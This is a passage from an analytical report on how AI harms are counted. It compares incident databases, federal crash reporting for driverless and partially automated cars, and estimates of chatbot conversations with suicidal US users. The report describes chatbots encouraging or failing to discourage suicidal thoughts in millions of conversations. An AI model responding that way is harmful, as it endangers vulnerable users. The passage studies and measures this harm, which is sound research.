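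The gaps found in other fields vary too widely to give a usable estimate for AI. Death certificates missed about 16% of the estimated COVID-19 deaths, while Texas crash narratives left out about 97% of the expected pregnant drivers. These examples probably also overrepresent large undercounts, because researchers are more likely to build a second count where they already suspect that the first is wrong. Some official counts do agree well with a second count, as they did for homicides.

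Unrecorded cases are harder to interpret for AI than for any of these fields. When researchers found police shootings missing from the records, they knew what had caused the deaths. But a record can omit a person's use of AI without omitting a harm, because the AI may not have contributed to what happened. Suppose that 1,000 people who died by suicide in some year had recently talked to a chatbot about their distress, that none of their death certificates mentioned these conversations, and that the chatbot made a difference in 20 of the deaths. The certificates would have missed 1,000 cases of AI involvement and 20 deaths attributable to AI. The evidence from other fields gives good reason to expect that unrecorded AI involvement is very common, but it can't establish whether the number of attributable deaths is 20, 200 or zero.

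## The case that AI harms are adequately counted or overcounted

The opposite view is that AI attracts more scrutiny than the human drivers and ordinary machines it replaces, so the AI totals include trivial bumps, duplicate stories and harms with other causes, while leaving out the deaths that AI prevents. Carmakers and state road-safety officials openly argue parts of this case. But much of the evidence comes from researchers who don't share the conclusion, including some who help run an incident database and believe that most AI harms go unreported.

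### Crashes that a human driver would never report

Until June 2025, federal rules made companies that run driverless cars report almost any contact. Their reports include a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot and another that was hit by a parking gate. Human drivers in the United States generally have to call the police only about an injury or about damage above roughly $1,000, and they usually tell nobody about a scraped bumper. Around half of all crashes, and even a third of injury crashes, go unreported, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a news release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group.

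When NHTSA asked to renew its crash reporting rules, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the car industry's trade group, argued that crash reports without the number of vehicles or miles driven can't support valid comparisons. It wanted NHTSA to ignore minor damage, because a gentle bump can easily cost more than $1,000 on a car covered in sensors, and to stop requiring reports on partial driving automation, since the driver remains in control. It also objected to having to check every crash a company hears about, from any source, to see whether it must be reported. Carmakers were already sending NHTSA about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year under older rules.

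NHTSA turned down most of these requests in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It kept the reports on partial automation, which it said had informed numerous investigations. It had already stopped requiring many reports of minor "fender benders". It also agreed that the data can't support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, because the reports exist to give early warning of defects. But it declined to collect mileage, which would have added to the companies' work. The carmakers hadn't asked for that change either, although missing mileage was one of their main complaints. IIHS (2026) did ask for it, calling for monthly mileage by location from every fleet. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* defended mandatory reporting as essential to NHTSA's safety work.

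Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, tried to make a fair comparison from the existing data. They took 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 on vehicles that can drive themselves without supervision under set conditions. These records described only 977 separate incidents, partly because General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise had each filed a report on every Cruise crash. The researchers dropped 239 incidents that happened off public roads, under human control or without a real crash, and two more with unusable descriptions. They read the remaining 736 descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159, or 22%.

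Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a rate per mile. Its cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin during the study period.

| Crashes counted | Number | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless Waymo cars, every incident left after cleaning | 372 | 7.4 |
| Driverless Waymo cars, incidents a reasonable person might report to police | 64 | 1.28 |
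| Human drivers in the same areas, crashes in police records | about 900,000 | 4.06 |

Waymo's crash rate is 83% higher than the human rate if every incident counts, and 68% lower if only police-reportable ones do. The first figure is unfair to Waymo because it compares all of Waymo's incidents, however minor, with only the human crashes that someone reported. A researcher could correct for this by adding an estimate of unreported human crashes. If half of human crashes go unreported, the human rate is about 8 per million miles, only slightly above Waymo's 7.4. But as Teoh and colleagues point out, this method assumes that the crashes people admit to in surveys are like the tiny contacts that companies have to report.

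The researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report, but errors in that judgement seem unlikely to account for Waymo's lower rate. For Waymo to match the human rate, about 203 of its 372 incidents would have to be police-reportable, which would mean the researchers wrongly rejected 139. Police involvement appeared in 68% of the federal reports they marked yes, 42% of those they marked maybe and 16% of those they rejected. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar test and classified 26.8% as reportable, compared with 21.6% for Teoh and colleagues. Raising Waymo's 64 crashes in the same proportion gives about 79, which would still put its rate roughly 60% below the human one.

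Jang also cautions that the companies write the descriptions themselves. In 18 of 241 crashes with a recorded injury, the description left out the injury and the model classified the crash as too minor to report. The same happened in 20 of 112 crashes with a recorded airbag deployment, where the description left out the deployment. Teoh and colleagues avoided the airbag problem by counting every crash with a recorded deployment as reportable, regardless of the description, but injuries missing from the descriptions could still have misled them.

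The federal data can make driverless cars look either more or less dangerous than they are. Companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even when it has little damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, against 159 in which the other vehicle did, so counting tow-aways exaggerates how serious these crashes were. But about half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside. Jang found that someone was injured in 28% of the crashes involving driverless cars, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%. Empty cars must therefore explain part of Teoh and colleagues' finding that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile.

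Waymo and the human drivers may also have driven on different kinds of streets. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo's advantage also varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. Waymo had only two crashes in Austin, too few to draw a conclusion.

The claim that harms are adequately counted is well supported for driverless taxis. Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in the federal reports for the period they studied and assumed that none were missing, because the press would have noticed. That assumption is reasonable for a few well-known fleets, but much less so for partial automation in privately owned cars, where a company may never hear about a crash. American chatbot companies have no comparable duty to report every conversation that goes badly.

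### Entries that are not AI harms

Some of what incident databases hold isn't harm from AI. Tuovinen, in *Death by AI*, searched three public databases for incidents that killed someone or could have. The largest group, with more than 50 incidents, involved robots, but a substantial portion of these robots were not controlled by AI. Industrial robots typically follow conventional programs, and human surgeons operate surgical robots by remote control. More than 30 other incidents were fatal accidents involving cars with some self-driving ability. Most of the cars were Teslas, and in many cases it was unclear whether Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. About 15 incidents were military. Several involved remotely controlled weapons with no AI, and in almost all of them a human operator decided to attack.

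Adding all of these up and calling the total "deaths caused by AI" would be overcounting. But one of the three databases, AIAAIC, covers algorithms and automation in general, so an ordinary industrial robot belongs there, and the mistake would be the reader's. Tuovinen sorted the incidents alone, describes the findings as tentative, and doesn't say how many of the robots lacked AI. The Autopilot cases are also uncertain, but not known to be false. If nobody knows whether Autopilot was on in 20 crashes, it could have been on in any number of them from zero to 20, and deleting all 20 would be as arbitrary as keeping them.

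Counts of AI incidents also depend on how an incident is defined. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined six AIAAIC entries from 2024 and thought that three might not qualify as AI incidents, depending on the definition. One was about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions, which embarrassed the journals, but it's hard to say whom it harmed. Six entries is a tiny sample, and AIAAIC says it collects controversies as well as incidents. Agarwal and Nene also found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents then in the AIID, so its total depends partly on how much time a few volunteers spend on it.

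The AIID also includes near misses, such as Uber's test cars running red lights, as its editors explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). The database's rules can make a count too low as well as too high. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues discuss whether to count such a case as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. If editors count it as one, it adds the same amount to the total as a single Uber car running a red light.

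The OECD's monitor may count the same harm more than once. Mengesha and colleagues explain that its software groups news stories into events using a rolling window of four days, so a later story may start a new event. Suppose a teenager dies in March, the parents sue a chatbot company in August, and the company settles in January. If newspapers report each step, the monitor may list three incidents for one death. It also picks up composite stories, which describe a pattern or a general danger instead of a particular event.

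Mengesha and colleagues ran into both problems when they looked for cases in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users. Their search of the OECD monitor returned eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, which looks like a sharp rise in cases. After they removed the composite stories and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

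A language model estimated how many instances of the harm each AIID entry described. For 2024, there were two entries and an estimated two instances. For 2025, there were only 12 entries, but the estimate was between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Six of the 12 entries were individual cases, and three were safety tests in which the testers drew out the harmful replies. The other three were composite entries: a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a statement by OpenAI about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. The last two accounted for nearly all of the increase in estimated instances.

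The total of 110,025 from this search counts conversations, and most of it comes from entries that don't describe particular people, so reporting it as the number of chatbot suicides would be badly wrong. But Mengesha and colleagues don't conclude that the databases exaggerate harm. They argue that so much goes unreported that even a database with some double counting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. Using percentages that OpenAI has published, they estimated that about 4 million conversations of this kind took place in 2025. If that estimate is even roughly right, 110,025 is far too low as a count of these conversations, despite being inflated.

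The argument that AI harms are undercounted is strongest for harms that rarely reach the news. When nearly every case is reported, as with deaths caused by driverless taxis, counting a few cases twice could push the total above the true number.

### Press attention and harms that never happened

Counts can also rise because reporters have become more interested in AI. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) grouped the AIID's news reports by subject. Coverage of robots fell significantly after 2018, while coverage of self-driving cars kept growing, which they took as a sign that journalists' interests had changed. The database took in fewer reports in 2022, which they attribute to data collection rather than to fewer incidents, and many more in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

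The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share of the coverage changes. A theme's share can fall even as the harm gets worse, if coverage of other themes grows faster.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), a group of state safety officials, thinks public attention is unfair to driverless cars. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people have expected these cars "to be flawless while quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause. Smart Cities Dive reports his argument that the cars should be judged on data from millions of miles, not on "a single viral video".

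Press attention is a good reason to distrust a trend, but it doesn't make the individual entries false. Reporters who look harder may find more of what was already happening. Coverage can also fall while the harm continues, as presumably happened in 2019, when there were fewer stories about robots injuring people.

Harms that AI prevents are even harder to count, because nobody reports a crash that didn't happen. For Waymo, the rates in Teoh and colleagues' study allow a rough estimate. At the human rate, 50 million miles would have produced about 203 police-reported crashes. Waymo had 64, about 139 fewer. The human rate would also have produced about 74 crashes with a known injury, compared with Waymo's 14.

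Deaths are too rare for this method to show much yet. Human drivers in these areas were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's mileage would have led to about 1.1 fatal crashes, but Waymo had none. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of the same record.

These estimates assume that each Waymo mile replaced a mile that a person would have driven. But driverless taxis travel empty between passengers, and Teoh and colleagues note that the benefit could shrink or reverse if the taxis add traffic. Nobody has comparable rates for chatbots. Suicide statistics don't include people who decide to live after talking to a chatbot, and there may be many such people or hardly any.

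Mengesha and colleagues agree that a full analysis has to weigh the harm AI prevents against the harm it causes. That comparison matters a great deal when deciding whether to allow driverless cars, but it doesn't correct a count of harms. If the cars prevent ten deaths and cause two, the count should still be two, and an engineer trying to prevent a third needs to know about both deaths.

### Medical error

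People who say that official figures miss many deaths can also get the number wrong. A well-known example is the dispute over medical error. *It's Time to Get a Better Accounting of What Kills Us*, a 2017 Scientific American editorial, describes a study in the *BMJ* which suggested that weak coding on death certificates hides fatal errors by doctors and hospitals. According to the study, medical error would rank as the third leading cause of death in the United States if it were coded properly. The CDC disputed the number. It accepted that errors go unreported, but mostly blamed fear of lawsuits and reluctance to admit wrongdoing rather than coding.

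An estimate of this kind could be too high. A researcher who doesn't trust death certificates usually turns to medical charts. Suppose a nurse gives an 88-year-old man with severe heart failure twice the correct dose of a drug, and he dies two days later. Two reviewers can agree that there was an error and still disagree about whether he would otherwise have lived another month. If the researcher counts every death with an error in the chart, the total may be much larger than the number of deaths that errors caused. Scaling up from a few hundred charts to a whole country then multiplies the overcount.

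Counting every suicide by a chatbot user as a death caused by AI would be the same mistake. The editorial also gives a firmer example of an undercount. Death certificates from 1999 to 2009 linked about 3% of traffic deaths to alcohol, while national traffic safety records put the number about seven times higher. This example is firmer because a blood test can show whether a driver had been drinking, and nobody has to decide what would have happened if the driver had been sober.

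### Too high and too low at once

A mistake on a death certificate can inflate the count for one cause of death and lower the count for another. Scientific American gives the example of a certifier who writes "lung cancer" when the tumour had spread from the ovaries. New York City once reported deaths from coronary heart disease at 1.7 times the national rate. The numbers fell after the city required physicians to take training in filling in the form, and the physicians also began to report other causes, such as serious infections, more accurately. Physicians had presumably been recording heart disease for deaths from other causes because it was convenient.

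AI incident databases can also both overcount and undercount harms. In Mengesha and colleagues' search for chatbot harms in 2025, the OECD monitor had 77 matching entries but only three separate cases, while the AIID had 12 entries, six of which were individual cases. The comparison isn't exact, because the two searches used different filters and the AIID's six could include people who had suicidal thoughts but did not harm themselves. Still, the OECD monitor seems to have held fewer real cases despite having more than six times as many entries. It counted some people several times and probably missed others.

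## The case for measuring rates instead of counting cases

Even if an incident database listed every AI harm exactly once, its total would not show whether AI systems were becoming more dangerous. Suppose a company's driverless taxis injure 10 people one year and 20 the next. The taxis have become twice as dangerous if they drove the same distance in both years, but half as dangerous if they drove four times as far in the second. In a real database, the rise could also come from greater press interest.

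Mengesha and colleagues therefore want to track trends in harm per use. They aren't opposed to collecting cases, and one of them, McGregor, founded the AIID. Their objection is that a count combines three quantities:

recorded cases = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

A count gives only the product, so if it doubles, any of the three could be responsible.

### From a question to a trajectory

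The analyst first defines a monitoring question by specifying who or what is at risk, what gives the harm an opportunity to happen, which event counts as the harm, and over what period. For chatbots, Mengesha and colleagues chose conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked in how many of these the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in each calendar year. A question about teenagers who died by suicide would be equally valid but have a very different answer, so the analyst has to state which question they chose.

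The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. The best evidence (Tier 1) is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as crash filings. In Tier 2, the analyst combines partial sources. In Tier 3, experts suggest a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst gives no estimate (Tier 4). The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result.

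Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate for each period. The directions of the two trends then place the question in one of four trajectories:

| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating: monitor closely | Escalating: act urgently |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding: continue the current approach | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |

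If the evidence can't establish the trends in both harm and exposure, the question is unclassifiable. Mengesha and colleagues reached that result for AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms. Recorded breaches fell from 117 to 50 at large firms but rose from 927 to 1,300 across the sector, so the trend in harm was unclear. There was no usable exposure figure either, because nobody had counted the failed attacks.

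### Chatbots and suicidal users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent.

To apply this figure to the United States, Mengesha and colleagues first estimated how many Americans used a chatbot each week. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024, of whom about 18%, or 25 million, were American. It had roughly 75% of the web traffic to the main chatbots, so dividing 25 million by 0.75 gives about 34 million American chatbot users. By December 2025, when ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users and a smaller share of the traffic, the estimate was 243 million. That is almost as many as the 249 million American adults who use the internet, so the estimate probably counts people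 more than once if they use several chatbots.

Taking 0.15% of these users gives about 51,000 relevant conversations a week in January 2024 and 365,000 a week in December 2025. The totals are about 4 million for 2024 and 12 million for 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues then used OpenAI's published test results to estimate how often the chatbot responded badly. They assumed a rate of 60% through July 2025, 20% in August and September, after OpenAI released GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update. The split within 2025 in the table below is a rough reconstruction that assumes steady user growth and matches their annual totals.

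| Period | Relevant conversations | Assumed share with poor responses | Conversations with poor responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January to July 2025 | 5.3 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August and September 2025 | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October to December 2025 | 4.3 million | 8% | 0.3 million |
| All of 2025 | 12 million | 33% | 4 million |

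The rate was 2.4 / 4 = 0.60 in 2024 and 4 / 12 = 0.33 in 2025. The number of poor responses rose by about two thirds, but exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell by almost half and the trajectory is Mitigating.

The 0.60 is an assumption, however. Mengesha and colleagues multiplied 4 million conversations by an assumed 60% and then divided by 4 million. The 0.33 is an average of the three assumed shares for 2025, weighted by the number of conversations. The whole decline therefore comes from OpenAI's test results, and OpenAI chose difficult cases for those tests. It warns that the "error rates are not representative of average production traffic", meaning ordinary use. If chatbots failed a tenth as often in ordinary use as in the tests, there would have been 240,000 poor responses in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. The rate would still have fallen by the same proportion, so the trend is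 more believable than the totals.

The size of the fall is also uncertain. Going from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction, but clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found only 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. A 52% reduction from 60% would leave about 29%. If that had been the share from August onwards, the rate for 2025 would be about 0.43 instead of 0.33, which is still an improvement but a much smaller one.

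The calculation depends on several other assumptions:

- The 0.15% that OpenAI estimated in October 2025 was also correct in every week of 2024 and 2025. The first users may have been different from the people who joined later.
- Other chatbots attract the same share of suicidal users as ChatGPT and respond equally well. Character.AI is popular with teenagers, and its characters tend to agree with users, so this is doubtful.
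- Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent are a fair stand-in for seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which is a broader category.
- Each user flagged in a week had one relevant conversation. Some people have several, and a conversation that continues into a second week counts twice.
- Everybody used the default model, although some users could choose another.

OpenAI adds that such conversations are so rare that small changes in how it detects them can greatly change the figures, and that it has to accept some false alarms.

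The harm in this example is a poor response, which may or may not have hurt anyone. According to the CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics*, 14.3 million American adults seriously thought about suicide in 2024. Many people would therefore bring such thoughts to a chatbot even if chatbots never made anyone worse. Estimating deaths or injuries from the 4 million poor responses would require knowing what happened to the users afterwards.

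Mengesha and colleagues tested the classification by simulating errors. They judged that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The simulation gave a weight of 58.6% to Mitigating, 31.6% to Unclassifiable and 9.8% to Escalating. But it treated the errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by a failure share. If there were twice as many conversations as estimated, there would also be twice as many poor responses, and the rate would not change. Only an error in the failure share would change the rate, and the simulation doesn't handle that error separately.

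Annual totals also hide a reversal. On the same assumptions, the number of poor responses was roughly 130,000 in January 2024, rose above 600,000 in July 2025, and fell back to roughly 130,000 by December. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can't detect a spike and reversal within a period. A reader told only that harm increased from 2024 to 2025 would not know that, by this estimate, most of the increase had disappeared by the end of 2025.

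### When reporting bias cancels out

One argument for rates is that they can be useful even when most harms go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues say that stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods using the same method of measurement. Suppose that harms rise from 1,000 to 1,500 while use triples from 1 million conversations to 3 million. The true rate falls by half, from 1,000 harms per million conversations to 500. What a database shows depends on the share of harms it records:

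| Share recorded, first year to second | Recorded cases | Recorded cases per million conversations | Apparent change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 10% | 100 to 150 | 100 to 50 | Falls by half |
| 10% to 30% | 100 to 450 | 100 to 150 | Rises by half |
| 10% to 5% | 100 to 75 | 100 to 25 | Falls by three quarters |

The apparent change in harms is the true change multiplied by the change in the share recorded. A database that misses 90% of harms every year still shows the right trend, apart from chance variation. But if harms halve while the recorded share doubles from 10% to 20%, the database shows no improvement.

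The share of cases that gets recorded changes over time, especially when a cause of harm is new. According to the COVID-19 estimates discussed earlier, death certificates identified about 67% of the deaths in the worst month of the first wave and 84% in the worst month of the second. Comparing the official counts for those two months would overstate the growth in deaths by about a quarter. News coverage of AI has probably changed more than that since the release of ChatGPT, so the assumption of stable bias is weak for databases built from news.

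The assumption can fail even when reporting is mandatory. Mengesha and colleagues also applied their method to automated driving systems, using 537 federally reported incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the estimated rate fell from 9.4 incidents per million miles to 5.4. The simulation gave Mitigating a weight of 91%.

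The mileage for 2025 depends on Waymo's share of all driverless miles, which Mengesha and colleagues put midway between 49% and 68%. The ends of that range give 2025 rates of about 4.4 and 7.5, both still below the 2024 rate. A bigger problem is the June 2025 change in the federal reporting rules, which ended many reports of minor bumps. If the true rate had stayed at 9.4, about 1,760 incidents would have been reported in 2025 under the old rules. If 60% of that year's miles came after the change, the new rules would have had to eliminate about 70% of the later reports to explain the whole decline. That would be a large cut, but Teoh and colleagues judged 78% of earlier incidents too minor for a police report. The federal threshold is different, so this doesn't settle how many reports disappeared, but the 91% seems too high.

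### Data collected for another purpose

A rate also needs suitable data, and regulators rarely collect data to compare the safety of AI systems. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that records can be accurate and useful for monitoring but still fail to support such comparisons. Its main example is California's disengagement reports. A disengagement happens when a test vehicle's automated system stops driving and a person takes over. Companies had to report these events and their test mileage, so it is easy to rank the companies by disengagements per mile.

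A cautious company may tell its test drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble, while another lets the car continue. The cautious company then has more disengagements and possibly fewer crashes. One company may also test on wide suburban roads and another in a crowded city centre. Ranking companies by disengagements would therefore be misleading even if they all reported their figures honestly.

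Lin and colleagues propose that anyone making a comparison first write an "evaluation contract" that specifies the claim, the outcome that would support it, the exposure, the conditions of use and how the data were produced. The proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested it or estimated any safety rates. It would still have helped with both of Mengesha and colleagues' examples, because an analyst would have had to ask in advance whether difficult test cases can represent ordinary conversations and whether the crash rules were the same in both years.

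Measuring rates also poses a practical problem, because the company that runs an AI system usually has the best exposure data and may benefit from a low rate. An outsider can find a lawsuit or a news story about a chatbot, but can't find out how many conversations about suicide took place unless the company publishes a figure. Lin and colleagues don't want to exclude companies from evaluations, since that would often make good evaluations impossible. They recommend openness about methods, outside audits and independent replication.

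### Excess deaths after Hurricane Maria

Researchers can sometimes estimate a total without identifying any individual case. For COVID-19, the CDC compared deaths from all causes with the number predicted from earlier years. This measure, excess mortality, doesn't depend on death certificates naming the right cause.

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, and the government soon put the death toll at 64. A study it then commissioned from George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths from September 2017 to February 2018, 22% more deaths than expected (GW Today, *GW Researchers*, 2018). The governor raised the official toll to match that estimate (Axios, *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study*, 2018).

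The researchers found that physicians had little guidance or training on certifying deaths in a disaster. If a woman with diabetes dies in October because the power is out and her insulin has spoiled, her physician may correctly write "diabetes" on the certificate, and her death is then not counted in the hurricane's toll. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* reports that 88.9% of the deaths after the storm had natural causes on the certificate. Deaths from diabetes, Alzheimer's disease and several other conditions each rose by more than 100 compared with the year before.

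The estimate depends on how many deaths are predicted without the hurricane. The same paper found only 1,650 more deaths in roughly the six months after the hurricane than in the same period a year earlier. But Puerto Rico's population fell from about 3.33 million to 3.05 million between mid-September and mid-February, according to the George Washington summary that Latino Rebels reposted, so fewer deaths would have been expected without the hurricane. The George Washington team adjusted for this migration and gave a 95% confidence interval of 2,658 to 3,290. An earlier Harvard study had estimated more than 4,600 deaths. One response to such disagreements, described in *Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States*, is to average 16 forecasting models instead of choosing one. Even the lowest figure for Maria, 1,650, is about 26 times the original official toll.

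### Why the same method could miss 100 suicides

Hurricane Maria suited this method because it arrived on a known date, affected a whole island and increased deaths by more than a fifth. Chatbots spread gradually, and any effect they have on suicides could be far smaller than normal year-to-year variation.

The United States had 48,824 suicides in 2024. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, give a provisional count of 48,789 for 2025, based on records received by May 10, 2026. By September, the 2025 count had risen to nearly 250 above the 2024 total, according to KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026). Updates to the records had therefore added more than 200 deaths.

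If suicides happen independently and at a constant underlying rate, the annual number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about its square root. For 49,000 suicides, that is about 221. An additional 100 deaths would be less than half a standard deviation, too few to distinguish from ordinary variation. Even a statistician who knew exactly how many suicides to expect would usually want an excess of at least 440 before ruling out chance. The expected number is also uncertain. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* gives a peak of 49,476 in 2022. The total fell to 49,316 in 2023, according to NIMH, the US government's mental health research institute. It fell by another 492 in 2024.

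An effect would be easier to detect in a smaller group. The American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026) gives the numbers by age for 2024, from which the chance variation follows:

| Age group | Suicides in 2024 | Standard deviation from chance | 100 extra deaths, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 48,824 | 221 | 0.5 |
| 15 to 24 | 5,915 | 77 | 1.3 |
| Under 15 | 491 | 22 | 4.5 |

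One hundred extra deaths among children under 15 would be obvious. Spread over people aged 15 to 24, they could still be chance.

A rise in suicides would not show what caused it, either. KFF found that firearm suicides reached a record in 2025 while suicides by other methods continued to fall, so several things were changing at once. Excess mortality also measures only the net effect. If chatbots contributed to 500 suicides and prevented 500 others, the total would be the same as if they had affected nobody.

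### What individual cases are needed for

Disaster researchers who use excess mortality still see a need for individual records. The National Academies' *A Framework for Assessing Mortality and Morbidity After Large-Scale Disasters* (2020) describes both individual counts and population estimates as essential. It points out that an excess-death estimate doesn't show which of the dead would have survived without the disaster. GW Today reports that the George Washington team planned to interview people in Puerto Rico about the circumstances of individual deaths, because the total did not show how the hurricane had killed people.

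Failure rates are also of little use in deciding compensation. A family that sues a chatbot company has to show what happened to one person, and a fall in the national failure rate from 0.60 to 0.33 has almost no bearing on that. Engineers also need individual cases. If a chatbot answers properly in the first hour of a conversation and badly in the fifth, the full conversation can show where its safeguards failed, while the average for all conversations may barely change.

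Rates are least useful for rare disasters. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research finding that severe crashes are so rare that it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving to demonstrate a difference in safety. If a software update stopped a fleet of driverless cars from recognising people in wheelchairs, the fleet's injury rate might look normal for months, but a proper investigation of the first death could reveal the fault within days. Mengesha and colleagues accept that their method will not identify new ways in which AI causes harm. The method also uses recorded incidents to set a minimum for its harm estimate. For chatbots in 2025, the minimum from the OECD monitor was four people harmed, which did almost nothing to narrow an estimate of 4 million poor responses.

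## Whether anyone learns that an AI system was involved

Counting harms and measuring their rates both depend on somebody finding out that an AI system was in use. Car crashes are a useful example because US rules require companies to report crashes involving driving automation, and federal investigators sometimes recover data from wrecked cars. Automation is easy to identify in a driverless taxi because nobody is at the wheel, and NHTSA expects the companies behind such vehicles to monitor all their crashes. Partial driving automation is harder to identify because someone is in the driver's seat whether the system is on or off. After a crash, the driver may be the only person who knows whether it was on, and that driver may be dead, may not remember, or may prefer not to say.

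### What companies have to report

The Standing General Order applies only to the companies it names, of which there were 106 in May 2026, including carmakers, developers of driving software and fleet operators. Individual drivers, independent dealers and government bodies have no duties under it. A named company must report a serious enough crash on a public road if its system was on during the crash or at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

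NHTSA uses a 30-second window because drivers often take over just before an impact. If a driver grabs the wheel two seconds before the car hits a truck, the system was off at the moment of the crash but may have steered the car into danger. NHTSA also wants to include cases in which a driver was confused about who was in control. But this also means that some reports have little to do with automation. If a driver switches the system off at a highway exit, then runs a red light 20 seconds later and causes a crash, the carmaker still has to report it.

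The duties are stricter for automated driving systems:

| Result of the crash | Partial automation | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
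| Other property damage | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated vehicle did the hitting |

These thresholds date from an amendment that took effect in June 2025. Before then, companies also had to report partial-automation crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow, and they had one day, not five, to report a death. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order, which advisers to the incoming president had reportedly wanted to scrap. But it objected that the amendment did nothing about companies that "drastically underreported" their crashes.

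In May 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve three more years of reporting on the same terms, and it plans to make the order a permanent regulation. It expects 43 companies to file about 3,704 reports a year on partial automation, an average of 86 each, but warns that the numbers will vary greatly. If one company files 85% of the reports, as Tesla has so far, the other 42 will average about 13 each.

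### Why the duty starts with notice

A company has to report a crash only once it has "notice" of it. Under NHTSA's broad definition, notice can come from the car's own data, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper. The company must report an alleged crash even if it hasn't verified the facts, because NHTSA wants to hear of crashes while the evidence is fresh. Some commenters on the 2026 renewal raised concerns about the definition, but NHTSA kept it.

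A company can't report a crash it hasn't heard about, however broad the definition. Before a report is due, it must learn both that a serious enough crash happened and that the system was on. Suppose a woman's car drifts into a barrier while steering itself, and the airbag goes off. She tells her insurer that she lost control. Even if the carmaker learns about the crash from the insurer, it may never learn that the car was steering itself, and then no report is due.

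NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, notes that most cars with partial automation belong to private owners, that many of these cars can't record or transmit much about the system, and that the manufacturer may not know of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Consumer Reports (2026) complains that the rule lets a carmaker avoid reporting crashes by not collecting the relevant data, and wants the duty to report to depend on what the carmaker is technically able to know.

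### Two crashes that Ford did not know about

The best-documented example comes from *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates crashes and recommends changes. The NTSB examined two crashes, eight days apart, that killed three people. Both involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, in a mode that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel.

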